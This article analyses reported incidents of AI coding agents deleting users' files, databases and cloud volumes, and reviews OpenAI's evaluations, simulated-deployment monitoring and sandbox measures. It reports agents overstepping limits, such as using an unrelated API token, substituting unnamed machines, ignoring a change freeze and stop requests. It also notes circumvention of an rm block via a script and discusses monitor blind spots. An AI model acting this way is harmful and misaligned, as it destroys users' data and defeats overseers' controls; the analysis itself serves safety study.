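export HOME=$(mktemp -d)
./run_tests.sh
rm -rf "$HOME"
```

The first line creates an empty temporary folder and points `HOME` to it, the second runs some tests, and the third deletes the folder `HOME` points to. This works if all three lines run in the same shell. But some harnesses start a new shell for each command, and in a new shell `HOME` has its original value. The third line then deletes the user's documents, settings and keys. `rm` doesn't move files to the Trash, so the owner needs a backup to restore them.

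In a fresh container, the third line deletes `/root`, which holds little of value. If the verifier tests the patch in a second container, the attempt still passes, so the agent could make this mistake throughout training without losing reward. Sottiaux doesn't mention training, so we can only guess whether this happened with Sol.

The error looks like carelessness with deletion. If the illustration is roughly right, the agent was mistaken about what its own earlier command had done, not about what the user kept on the machine. Running `echo "$HOME"` before the deletion would have shown the problem.

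Sottiaux's explanation doesn't fit the case of Lemos's database. According to Vaughan, Sol chose to run "destructive integration tests" without being asked. Integration tests check that the parts of a program work together, and they often empty a database first so that every run starts the same way. In a task image, that database exists only for the tests. We would need the record of Sol's commands to tell whether it mistook the live database for a test copy or never considered the difference.

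OpenAI announced fixes in July and August. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* reports that in July the company was changing the developer message (standing instructions sent to the model with every request), steering users toward safer permission settings, and adding safeguards to the harness. According to Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*, in August it told Codex not to reuse system variables such as `HOME`, strengthened the automatic checks on risky deletions, and added reinforcement learning aimed at destructive behavior. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026) adds that Codex now verifies the target of a deletion command before running it. Both August accounts are second-hand summaries.

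The added training is the most relevant of these measures because it means OpenAI thought changing what the model learns could reduce the behavior. It doesn't show that clean containers caused the behavior, since a penalty can suppress a mistake whatever its cause.

Claude made a very similar mistake in August 2026. Sebastien Guillemot, a developer, was annoyed that his agents left junk in `/tmp`, the folder for temporary files, so he asked Claude to write a script that would give each agent its own folder there and delete it afterwards. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* relies on Guillemot's account of what followed. Claude tested whether the script would refuse to delete `/tmp` and the home directory, and it correctly treated both as dangerous. But the test had stored the path of the home directory in a variable, and the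 cleanup step after the test used a variable with the same name, so it deleted the home directory.

Guillemot stopped the process too late to save 700 gigabytes of data, including a week's work. He recovered most of it from Git, session logs and other sources.

The commands would have done no lasting harm in a container. But this is a poor example of a default assumption, because Claude wrote the careless cleanup code just after the test had confirmed that the script must not delete the home directory.

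Tom's Hardware suggests a change of model as another cause. Anthropic's harness had flagged the work as risky and switched from Fable to Opus 5, then to the older Opus 4.8, which made the mistake. Fable might have detected the repeated variable name, but no one has reported running the same job with it. GPT-5.6 Sol also confused its variables, although it was a flagship model.

### Windows folders that the agent misread

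In September 2026, a developer asked Claude Code to make a series of repairs to software that analyzed old stock-options data. Claude was to copy the relevant files, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* relays the story from a single Reddit post, which has since disappeared.

Ten of the eleven repair jobs went smoothly. The last was to replace an old test copy of the files with a new one. Claude treated everything in the old copy as part of the copy, but 614 of its folders were *junctions*, Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead to other folders. These led to the developer's live files. The cleanup followed the links and deleted about 55,550 files in under two minutes. Only about 7,300 of those were meant to be deleted, and the other 48,218 were live.

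It also destroyed the stored file contents in the project's Git repository. Git could still list thousands of filenames but couldn't restore the files. Reddit users suggested recovery software, but TechRadar reports no successful recovery.

In a fresh container, the cleanup would have been safe because the links would have had no live files to lead to. Linux containers also use symbolic links instead of junctions, and `rm -rf` removes the symbolic links inside a folder without touching their targets. An agent with long experience of Linux would have good reason to think that a folder full of links is safe to delete. Windows tools are less consistent. For example, before version 3.8, Python's standard function for deleting a folder also emptied any folders that junctions inside it pointed to.

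If the post is accurate, this is the clearest example in the collection of a false belief about existing state. Claude broke the instruction to leave the originals alone, but it doesn't seem to have disregarded it, because it had made the copies as asked. The Windows `dir` command labels junctions, so a check would have taken a few seconds.

A month earlier, another Reddit user had asked Claude Opus 5 to back up a computer. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* again relies on a single Reddit post. Claude was using a Unix-style shell on Windows, where `/c/Users` is another way of writing `C:\Users`. It apparently mistook the user's profile folder under `/c/Users` for a backup it had made in the wrong place, and used `rm -rf` to delete the folder and all its files. The article doesn't mention a recovery.

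On a Linux machine, the folder `/c/Users` wouldn't normally exist. If an agent found one there, it would most likely have created the folder by accident earlier, and deleting it would be sensible. The mistake fits the default-assumption claim well, including the idea that agents trained in containers may take a user's files for their own leftovers. But the agent may also have simply confused two ways of writing a path, as people who use Unix tools on Windows commonly do.

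### A Terraform record from another computer

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which teaches data engineering online. On the evening of 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code to move another website to AWS, Amazon's cloud. He wrote about what happened in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* and gave further details in an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

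He managed his cloud systems with Terraform, a program that builds them from a written description and uses a *state file* to record what it has built. He wanted the new site to share a setup with the course platform to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Claude advised him to keep them separate, but he overruled it.

Grigorev had recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. Without it, Terraform had no record of the course platform and planned to build everything again. The plan listed about a hundred items to create, but Grigorev had expected five or six. Claude Code was running in a mode that skips permission checks, so it had already begun creating them when he stopped it.

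Grigorev told Claude to leave production alone, show him a list of the duplicates and delete only those. While Claude worked, he fetched an archive of the old Terraform folder and pointed Claude to it for comparison. Claude unpacked the archive in its working folder, which replaced the new state file with the old one, and Grigorev didn't notice. When some of the duplicates proved hard to delete, Claude proposed `terraform destroy`, which deletes every resource listed in the state file. Claude wrote that removing the duplicates through Terraform would be "cleaner and simpler" because Terraform had created them. Grigorev agreed and let the command run.

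The command deleted the course platform's servers, network and database, along with the database's automatic backups. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and scores, and one table had 1,943,200 rows. Grigorev paid for a higher level of support, which added about 10% to his bill. Amazon's staff found a copy that he couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

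Fortune (2026) attributes the disaster to "a small setup mistake on a new laptop", which explains the duplicates but not the deletion. Terraform created the duplicates because the old state file was missing from the new laptop, and it deleted the original resources because that file was later transferred there. If the file had stayed on the old computer, `terraform destroy` would have removed only the duplicates, because the new state file listed nothing else.

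The duplicates illustrate the default assumption that nothing exists yet, although it came first from Terraform, which builds everything when it finds no state file. This is correct at the start of a project, when a missing state file is normal. Grigorev's new laptop had no state file either, like a fresh container, but his infrastructure already existed.

Running the agent in a new container would not have prevented the deletion if the container had access to the AWS account and the old state file, because the platform was not on the laptop. Without access to the account, the agent could not have harmed the platform.

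Claude gave its reason for running `terraform destroy` before the deletion, so the reason has some value as evidence. It suggests that Claude was wrong about what the state file contained. Grigorev made the same mistake, but Claude had unpacked the archive itself and could have seen what was in the file. Terraform can also list everything it would destroy without destroying it. Grigorev says he doesn't blame Claude, since he approved the command and had told Claude about the archive before checking that the cleanup was finished.

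### One call to delete a production volume

PocketOS makes software for car-rental companies. Its founder, Crane, describes what happened on 24 April 2026 in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Cursor's agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy for trying out changes, when it ran into a problem with a password or key. To fix the problem, it deleted a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider.

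To do this, the agent needed an API token, a string of characters that gives a program access to a service. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses, but it allowed any action in his account. The agent sent Railway a single `volumeDelete` command with the volume's identifier, and Railway immediately deleted the volume, which held the production database. Crane says the whole event took nine seconds.

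Crane wrote his account about 30 hours later, when he believed the backups were gone too. He had restored a three-month-old copy and was helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records and emails. Railway then recovered the data, which Abdelwahab confirms on the company's behalf in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The deletion had only made the backups look unavailable, and Railway also keeps separate disaster backups elsewhere. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes Crane's announcement of the recovery on 27 April.

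Both sides agree about the token and the command, so this case has better support than those that rest on one post. They disagree about who is to blame, and each has an interest in the answer. Crane writes that every Railway token has full powers. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious.

It is harder to tell what the agent believed. In its apology, it said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. Journalists have treated this as an admission, but Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that such statements are generated text. A model asked why it deleted a production database would probably say it had guessed, whether or not it had. The command is equally consistent with the agent never having considered what else the volume might hold.

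The agent also quoted a rule against destructive Git commands that the user hadn't requested. Deleting a volume isn't a Git command, so the agent broke the purpose of this rule but not its wording. Crane says the rules it quoted match Cursor's standing instructions and those of his own project, and anyone reading them would understand that they were meant to prevent this kind of action. It is therefore fair to say that the agent disregarded an instruction, though this isn't certain.

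In a fresh container with no token, Railway would have rejected the command. The agent may have learned to search for the token in training, because a password in a task image's files is often one that the agent is supposed to use. Deleting a broken database and creating a new one is also often the quickest repair in a task image. But the agent could also have learned both habits from reading about how people fix servers in a hurry.

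### Three shorter cases

The best-known early case involved Replit, a company whose agent builds software for people who may not be programmers. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out the agent and had declared a freeze on all changes. Fortune reported that the agent nonetheless ran commands that wiped a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The agent told him that he couldn't roll the database back to an earlier state, but he tried anyway and recovered the data.

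The details come from Lemkin's posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data while working in development. In a container with its own test database, the same commands would have done no lasting harm. Because the agent acted despite the freeze, this is mainly a case of disregarding an instruction. Its wrong advice about recovery could also have made a temporary loss permanent.

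In the same month, a user of Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, reported losing files that the agent had tried to move into a folder that didn't exist. When a program moves files one at a time to a missing folder, the first move can rename the file to the folder's name, and each later file can overwrite the previous one. The agent was mistaken about the result of its own work.

These commands would have done harm even in a fresh container. The task was about the files that went missing, so a verifier that checked for them would have given no reward. The mistake happened even though training in containers should discourage it.

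In the third case, reported by TechRadar, Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, tested an agent called OpenClaw on a small toy inbox in February 2026, and it worked as intended. When she gave it access to her real inbox, it began deleting and archiving hundreds of messages and continued despite her repeated instructions to stop. Much like a test in a clean container, the toy inbox gave her little information about how the agent would behave with years of real mail. As in the Replit case, the agent acted against explicit instructions, regardless of what it assumed about the messages.

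### How the cases compare

The table also includes a script, described below, by an earlier Codex model, GPT-5.3. "Harmless" means the commands would not have destroyed anything anyone needed.

| Case | In a fresh container | Likeliest error | Source of the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, home directories | Harmless | Careless deletion | Users' posts; OpenAI confirms the pattern |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, production database | Harmless with a test database | False belief or carelessness | One user's post |
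| Claude, 700 GB home directory | Harmless | Careless deletion | The user's own account |
| Claude Code, 614 junctions | Harmless | False belief about existing state | One Reddit post, since deleted |
| Claude Opus 5, Windows profile | Harmless, as the folder wouldn't exist | False belief about existing state | One Reddit post |
| DataTalks.Club | Harmless without access to AWS | False belief about existing state, shared by the user | The owner's account and interview |
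| PocketOS | Harmless without the token | Carelessness or false belief; arguably a disregarded instruction | The owner and Railway agree on the command |
| Replit | Harmless with a test database | Disregarded instruction | The user's posts; Replit confirms the deletion |
| Gemini CLI | Destructive | False belief about the agent's own work | One user's report |
| OpenClaw, real inbox | Harmless with a toy inbox | Disregarded instruction | The user's account, relayed by TechRadar |
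| GPT-5.3 Codex, backslash | Probably breaks the episode | Slip in a script | One Reddit user |

The second column is a weak test of the claim about clean machines, because almost any deletion is harmless where there is nothing to lose. Even a person's worst mistake at work would usually count as harmless there. A "harmless" entry means that training wouldn't have punished the behavior, but not that training taught it. The test is more useful when the answer is "destructive", as with Gemini CLI, because clean machines are then a poor explanation.

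The third column doesn't support one claim about training over the other. False beliefs are more prominent in cases where links, paths or records work in unfamiliar ways, while careless deletions are more prominent when an agent is cleaning up after itself. More than half the cases involve cleanup. In the DataTalks.Club case, for example, the agent was cleaning up duplicates it had helped to create. Agents also clean up in containers, but they rarely need to distinguish their own files from someone else's there.

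### Permissions, backups and deletion without confirmation

Vaughan attributes the July deletions to permissions. He writes that every reported case happened in full-access mode, without Codex's sandbox or approval prompts. This matches Sottiaux's account, in which auto review, a separate check that rejects risky actions, was also off. A sandbox that confined the agent to its project would have prevented the loss of the home directories, whatever the reason for the command.

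But permissions only determine whether a bad command takes effect. According to Techzine, Sottiaux himself says the behavior is undesirable even when a user has deliberately turned the protections off. Agents may also look for ways around a restriction. In his interview, Grigorev recalls a post about someone who blocked `rm -rf`, and Codex then wrote a Python script to delete the files instead. This is hearsay, but if it is true, the agent treated a file protection as an obstacle to finishing the task.

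One later report is an exception to the pattern of agents having full access, and the agent may not be at fault. *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, includes a Mac user's report that a friend's Documents folder was emptied on 22 September 2026, the day the friend first used the app. The sandbox was on, the task was to fill in a spreadsheet, and the session log contains no command that deleted or moved the folder's contents. If the log is complete, the deletion didn't come from a command the model issued. The app itself or an unrelated program might have emptied the folder, which would have nothing to do with how the model was trained.

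Whether a loss was permanent or lasted a day depended on backups. Guillemot had no daily backup, and the developer with the junctions apparently had no copy on a remote server. Grigorev had nightly backups, but Amazon's service deleted them with the database. He now keeps copies that neither Terraform nor the database controls, and a separate nightly job tests Amazon's automatic backup by restoring it to a new database. He also took away the agent's permission to run Terraform commands, although Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, remarks that none of Grigorev's precautions involved changing the agent.

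The data loss at PocketOS is the strongest case for blaming infrastructure. Customers who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through the API were immediate. An ordinary script with a wrong identifier could have done the same damage as the agent. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, another customer asks for help after losing a volume on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS did. A Railway employee replies that the API deletes volumes permanently and that the 48-hour window covers only the website. Railway extended the window to the API in *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May.

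That change would have made the PocketOS deletion a nuisance instead of a crisis, even with the same model. Masad responded similarly at Replit by separating development databases from production ones and improving the rollback system. Companies can make such changes in days without knowing why an agent went wrong, so we can infer little about the cause from their choice of remedy.

### Mistakes that people also make

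People also delete production databases without AI. Ozar (2019) published a story from someone new to Microsoft's SQL Server who was importing a file into a production database. The newcomer ticked a box labeled "drop destination tables first", expecting it to delete only the table that the import would replace, but it deleted every table in the database. In *The worst 7PM in my software engineering career*, Vince, a developer at a French startup, describes losing a production database on a Friday evening, when the team was developing directly on the live system.

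The newcomer's mistake resembles Grigorev's, since in both cases a command covered more than the person who gave it realized. Both mistakes can be explained without a theory about training containers.

The GPT-5.3 Codex case is even closer to an ordinary slip. According to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT 5.3 Codex erases entire hard drive thanks to tiny error*, a Reddit user wanted a script to remove temporary Python folders, and a misplaced backslash made it erase the drive instead. Notebookcheck calls it a typo that could have happened to anyone. Training in containers should discourage this slip, because an agent that erases a container's whole disk also erases its own tools and the project, and will usually fail the task. But the failure has no such effect if the training system wrongly classifies the resulting crash as a server fault and leaves the attempt out.

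The side-effect claim could still be true even though people make similar mistakes. A model could learn a mistake from human scripts and keep making it because nothing in training discouraged it. People who have deleted their home directory tend to be wary of `rm -rf` for years. An agent that does the same in a container gets a new container for the next episode, and nothing in its reward makes it more careful.

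If this matters, agents should confuse variables and paths less often when the mistake would break the task than when it would only damage files the tests never open. A developer could check this by putting files the task needs and files the tests never open in the same containers, then comparing how often agents lose each kind. News reports can't provide this comparison, because users seldom have anything to report when a mistake breaks a test.

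## What developers changed and measured

The closest thing to a published test of whether different training would prevent losses comes from OpenAI. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), the safety report for a coding model, the company writes that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's edits during an episode. It lists `rm -rf`, `git reset --hard`, `git push --force` and `git clean -xfd` as dangerous commands that can follow from an instruction as mild as "clean the folder". (The `x` makes `git clean` delete ignored files too, and these often include the one with the passwords.)

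This is what we would expect if training on clean machines were the cause, because an agent used to working alone is likely to mistake an unfamiliar change for its own error and undo it. But OpenAI doesn't say why the models behaved this way. An agent may also revert an edit because the edit breaks the tests, regardless of who the agent thinks made it.

### A simulated user in the training container

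OpenAI responded by adding a "user model" to the reinforcement learning, which played the part of a person working on the same files. OpenAI describes the method in two sentences, so the filename and commands below are invented, but an episode would go roughly like this:

1. The agent starts a coding task in its container and edits `checkout.py`.
2. While it works, the simulated user changes the same file in a way that conflicts with the agent's edit.
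3. The agent discovers the change when it next opens the file, or when `git diff` lists lines it didn't write.
4. It can throw the user's lines away with `git restore checkout.py`, or it can fit its own work around them.
5. If it reaches the end of the episode without reverting the user's changes, it receives positive reinforcement.

This raises both q and L in the earlier model of when a check is worthwhile, because the container now holds something that belongs to somebody else, and destroying it reduces the agent's reward. OpenAI doesn't disclose how large the reward was or how many episodes included a simulated user, although both determine how much care the training encourages.

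To measure the effect, OpenAI built an evaluation of whether a model preserves a user's changes and avoids destructive actions. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the model trained with the simulated user, scored 0.75, compared with 0.70 for GPT-5.1-Codex and 0.66 for GPT-5-Codex.

The rise in scores is weak evidence that the simulated user helped. GPT-5.1-Codex gained 0.04 over its predecessor, apparently without a simulated user, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gained 0.05 with one. The models also differ in other ways. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to keep working after the harness condenses a long session, which could help the model remember which edits were its own and which were the user's.

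OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks the evaluation contains, so chance could also explain a gain of this size. With 100 tasks, the standard error of the difference between 0.70 and 0.75 would be about 0.06, larger than the difference itself. With 1,000 tasks, it would be about 0.02, and chance would be an unlikely explanation.

Even if the simulated user caused all of the improvement, edits made during a task differ from old data. An agent is likely to notice that a file has changed since it last read it, especially if its own code stops working. Three-year-old notes don't change during the session, and the agent may never open them. An agent could therefore learn to leave new edits alone and still delete a folder's contents without checking them.

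### The scores of later models

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) reports the same training for GPT-5.2-Codex, which scored 0.76. For GPT-5.3-Codex, in February 2026, OpenAI kept the simulated user and added instructions to the Codex harness telling the model to clear up conflicting edits with the user before continuing. The blogger thezvi, in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, reports that this model scored 88% and notes the remaining 12%. bayesiansapien (2026) reproduces the next two models' scores, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) extends the series to July 2026.

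| Model | Avoidance score | Known measures against overwriting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | None reported |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 | None reported |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | Simulated user in training |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | Simulated user in training |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | Simulated user in training; extra instructions in the harness |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | Extra instructions, by OpenAI's later account |
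| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 at launch, 0.88 when retested | Extra instructions, by OpenAI's later account |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | Training, without extra cautious instructions |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (mid-priced) | 0.81 | Training, without extra cautious instructions |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (cheapest) | 0.73 | Training, without extra cautious instructions |

The largest gain, from 0.76 to 0.88, came when OpenAI added the instructions. The score then fell when OpenAI stopped relying on them. OpenAI says in the GPT-5.6 card that it tested and released earlier models with extra prompting to prevent overwriting, and that it trained GPT-5.6 to do without it. Much of the gain may therefore have come from the instructions. If so, the simulated user contributed less than the full series suggests.

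thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, calls this "a scary place to see performance going backwards", although he approves of building the protection into the model. The decline is hard to interpret because GPT-5.5 may have had the extra instructions when it scored 0.88, in which case Sol took a harder test.

A newer Codex model could also have scored better than an older one just because it was more capable. OpenAI describes the same approach to training for all three GPT-5.6 models, yet their scores range from 0.73 to 0.83, and the most capable model scored highest.

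OpenAI's description of the evaluation has also changed. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes it as a test of whether the agent preserves a user's changes. In the GPT-5.6 version, the agent has to avoid overwriting "user changes and data" that OpenAI has planted in the environment to trip it up. Planted data is closer to the existing state of a user's machine, particularly if it is there when the agent starts, but OpenAI doesn't say whether it is. In 17% of these tasks, Sol overwrote something it should have kept.

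An agent can score perfectly on avoidance by doing nothing, so OpenAI also reports how often a model both finished the task and left the planted material alone. GPT-5.5 and its successor, Sol, each did both in 44% of tasks, though the equal scores don't make losing a file any less harmful to a user. Dividing by the avoidance scores shows that GPT-5.5 finished 50% of the tasks in which it left the material alone, and Sol finished 53%.

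Bayesiansapien's copy of the table has two more measures. "Perfect reversion" scores range from 0.18 to 0.52, and scores for preserving the user's work range from 0.53 to 0.57. Judging by the names, the agent has to undo its own changes exactly while leaving the user's in place, which requires it to know which changes are its own. If so, the models are much worse at separating their own work from a user's than the avoidance scores suggest.

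According to eido-askayo (2026), a summary of the GPT-5.5 card, GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 Thinking in OpenAI's internal coding sessions, mostly in minor ways such as treating existing work as its own. This could mean that the model handled other people's files as though it had made them, as the argument about training containers predicts. It could also mean that the model claimed credit for someone else's work, which would be a problem of honesty rather than file safety.

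None of these scores can be compared with scores for Claude or Gemini. As thezvi complains, Anthropic and OpenAI mostly run their detailed evaluations on their own models, which makes it hard to tell whether a score is good. If OpenAI ran the same test on a model from a company with a different training setup, the result would be at least weak evidence of whether the setup matters.

### Training a model to ask

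OpenAI has had more success in getting models to ask before they act, at least when they operate programs on a computer. The GPT-5.6 card reports that when the rules required confirmation, Sol asked for it in 98% of financial transactions, 99% of important communications and 93% of general cases. OpenAI trained the models to follow a written confirmation policy, which software developers can adjust for their own products.

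So an agent trained with reinforcement learning can still stop to ask. But a payment is easy to recognize and list in a policy. An `rm` command looks the same whether it deletes a cache or a user's thesis, so the agent has to examine the files to tell whether the policy applies.

OpenAI also treats unnecessary questions as a fault. One of its tests checks whether agents avoid work by asking permission when the task is already clear and no policy requires them to ask. Users find such questions annoying, but a training system that discouraged them would have to tell which questions were unnecessary, and in a fresh container, asking before deleting a folder nearly always is.

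### An experiment that would separate the two claims

OpenAI has not published an ablation, in which the same model is trained again without one ingredient, such as the simulated user. An ablation of the simulated user would show whether it works, but not which claim about clean machines is right, because adding the simulated user both puts someone else's work in the container and rewards the model for leaving that work alone.

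A better experiment would train three copies of one model, on the same tasks and for the same length of time:

| Copy | Containers during training | Old files and the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Fresh task images only | There are none |
| Cluttered | Task images with years of old files | The verifier ignores them |
| Protected | The same cluttered images | The agent loses reward if it damages them |

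The researchers would then give all three copies the same jobs on machines with valuable data and record every command. If the Cluttered copy destroyed less than the Clean copy, the empty containers would be part of the problem. The missing penalty would be part of the problem if the Protected copy destroyed less than the Cluttered copy. The researchers could also tell from the commands whether a copy had learned to check before deleting or had only become reluctant to delete anything.

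The 2026 work on cluttered machines described earlier includes parts of this experiment, but not the comparison. *SWE-Residual* doesn't train separate copies to compare. Training on the machines from *Agent World Model in the Wild* would resemble the Cluttered row. Zhong and colleagues changed the filesystem but not the training.

### GPT-5.6 Sol in simulated deployment

Test scores are weak evidence of how often an agent causes harm in ordinary work. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI tried to estimate this rate using records of its own employees' sessions with coding agents. It cut each record off at some point and had both GPT-5.5 and Sol continue from there. An automatic monitor then classified the final turn of each continuation by type of misbehavior and by severity, from 0 to 4.

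A coding agent's commands change things, so the new model could delete a real cloud server if its commands ran for real during the replay. OpenAI therefore has another model make up the result of each command. This simulator has the project's code in a container, exactly as it was at the time, along with the original record, a collection of earlier commands and their results, and read-only connections to other services. When OpenAI asked Sol to pick the real session out of a pair, Sol chose the simulated one 42% of the time. With a perfect simulation, it would do so 50% of the time.

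Severity 3 covers misaligned behavior that a reasonable user "would likely not anticipate and strongly object to". OpenAI's examples include deleting data from cloud storage without asking, disabling monitoring, and uploading possibly sensitive data to an unapproved service. Severity 4 covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan, and OpenAI has seen such actions only in artificial tests of the monitor.

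OpenAI reports that Sol took severity 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5. Vaughan puts the rates of destructive behavior at 0.003% for GPT-5.5 and 0.019% for Sol, and news coverage of the July deletions repeated the comparison. The system card shows its rates in a chart and confirms in the text that they rose, but it doesn't state either number, so both figures are best treated as second-hand.

They also probably don't cover everything at severity 3. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the chart's longest bar at 0.00251 (about 0.25%), and thezvi identifies that bar as circumventing restrictions. If all these readings are right, Sol got around restrictions about 13 times as often as it destroyed data.

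The monitor classified one turn from each continuation, so the natural unit is a turn, meaning the agent's work in response to one message. Over a million turns, the rates would give these totals:

| Model and behavior | Reported rate | Expected cases in a million turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, destructive | 0.003% | 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, destructive | 0.019% | 190 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, circumventing restrictions | 0.251% | 2,510 |

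A million sessions would produce more cases than a million turns, because a session usually has several turns. If each session had ten turns and the risk were the same in every turn, Sol would do something destructive about 1,900 times.

Vaughan instead applies the rate to single actions. He argues that someone whose agent takes thousands of actions a day will almost certainly suffer a destructive one within a working week. At 3,000 actions a day, there would be nearly three destructive actions a week. But one turn can contain dozens of actions. If the rate is applied to turns, someone who sends the agent 100 messages a day would have about a 9% chance of a destructive turn in a five-day week, which is still far too high for a computer without backups.

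Vaughan also calls the rise 6.3-fold, but with figures this small, rounding alone could put the true ratio anywhere from about 5 to 8. The reliability of the ratio also depends on the number of turns, which OpenAI's description of the method doesn't state. In 100,000 turns, for instance, the rates would amount to 3 cases for GPT-5.5 and 19 for Sol.

Sol's 17% failure rate in the overwriting test is consistent with its 0.019% rate here, because the test always gives the agent something to overwrite and most turns in ordinary work probably don't. If Sol failed 17% of the time when there was something to overwrite, that situation would need to arise only about once in 900 turns to produce the lower rate.

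### Why Sol did worse than GPT-5.5

OpenAI attributes the behavior to the model's eagerness to finish the task and to its reading instructions permissively, treating anything not clearly forbidden as allowed. It suspects that the increase is partly due to Sol's greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings. Instructions that emphasize persistence can strengthen the effect.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user had authorized Sol to delete virtual machines 1, 2 and 3. Sol couldn't find them where it looked, so it chose 5, 6 and 7 without asking, stopped the programs running there and forcibly removed working folders. It later acknowledged that uncommitted work on machine 6 might be lost.

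In a training container, any machine the agent can find is probably part of the task, so substituting it for the one named might do no harm. But Sol had the right names and knew it hadn't found those machines. A false belief that the substitutes were empty may have contributed, but the more obvious failure was that Sol went ahead without permission.

OpenAI hasn't published the training environments for GPT-5.5 or Sol, but if both models trained in clean containers, the containers alone can't explain why Sol was worse. Longer or more intense training of the same kind could have strengthened the habit. So could a change unrelated to existing files, such as rewarding persistence on hard problems.

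Results from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, favor the broader explanation. On more than 100 coding tasks, Sol broke rules or exploited loopholes more than any public model METR had evaluated, according to Transformer. A model can usually exploit a loophole in a test without having a false belief about what is on the disk. If it generally does whatever will finish the task, it will sometimes damage somebody's files in the process.

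### Harm that the monitor can miss

OpenAI's monitor judges misalignment from the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. The simulation is therefore better at detecting destructive actions when the agent's reasoning mentions what will be destroyed. If Sol writes that a folder contains someone's results and deletes it anyway, that reasoning is good evidence of misalignment, but it may look innocent if Sol deletes the folder without considering its contents.

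The home-directory deletions are an example of the second problem. In the post that Willison reprints, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux calls them "an honest mistake". The agent mistakes the home directory for a temporary folder and presumably describes it that way in its reasoning. The simulated rates could therefore omit some of the losses users care about most.

The setup may also hide some of them. The simulator has an exact copy of the project but not of the employee's whole computer. If Sol lists the home directory when the original agent didn't, the simulator has little information about its contents and may invent a plausible, tidy listing.

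The monitor may also exaggerate the rise. In another test, OpenAI checked whether a monitor that reads only the reasoning can detect when an agent has mishandled a user's files. The monitor caught Sol much more easily than GPT-5.5, because Sol was more explicit about its plans to delete, revert or modify what was already in the workspace. OpenAI warns that the result means Sol's destructive actions were easier to see, not necessarily more common. The same warning should apply to the simulated deployment. OpenAI saw a similar increase when it monitored Sol's real use inside the company, but that comparison would have the same bias if the monitor also relied on reasoning there.

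Sol's openly stated plans are some of the better evidence on the two claims. When an agent writes that it will revert changes made before it started, it has detected them. Those cases fit the side-effect claim but not the default-assumption claim. But they come from a test designed to tempt the agent, so they don't show which kind of error is more common on users' machines.

OpenAI treats the simulation as a signal about risks inside the company, not as a measurement of safety for the public, because its employees work on unusual projects and often use the highest reasoning settings. OpenAI says it updated Sol and Luna in August but kept the July versions in Codex, so the update wouldn't explain any drop in Codex deletions that month.

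### Warnings in the prompt

Codex's standing instructions include a warning that the model may be in a "dirty git worktree", a project folder with uncommitted changes. They also tell it not to revert changes it didn't make unless the user asks. The warning gives the model information about users' computers that it would not get from training in fresh task images.

Adding such a warning takes little work, and the rise to 0.88 suggests that instructions of this kind help. But the warning covers only Git, so an agent could obey every word and still delete the PostgreSQL database from the web-shop example, a folder of photographs and a cloud volume. It also works only while the model keeps following it, and the surveys of public reports include many agents that ignored an instruction or lost track of one in a long session.

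### Sandboxes and automatic review

A sandbox works even when the model doesn't follow instructions. By November 2025, Codex ran commands in a sandbox by default on macOS and Linux, and OpenAI made this the default on Windows the next month. The sandbox blocks network access and limits file edits to the current workspace, normally the project folder. This protects the home directory unless the user has chosen it as the workspace.

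The sandbox leaves everything inside the workspace exposed, including half-finished edits, untracked notes and any data stored next to the code. This is a large gap, since 58% of the harm in the survey by Zhong and colleagues occurred inside the project. The sandbox also restricts writing more than reading, so an agent may still find a password in another folder, although it can do less with what it finds if it has no network access.

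Users can also approve running a command with full access if it fails in the sandbox. In the web-shop example, the agent's first attempt to reach the database might fail because of the network block. The agent would then ask to run the command outside the sandbox, and a developer who wanted the tests to work would have a good reason to agree. If they did, the three commands would do the same damage as before.

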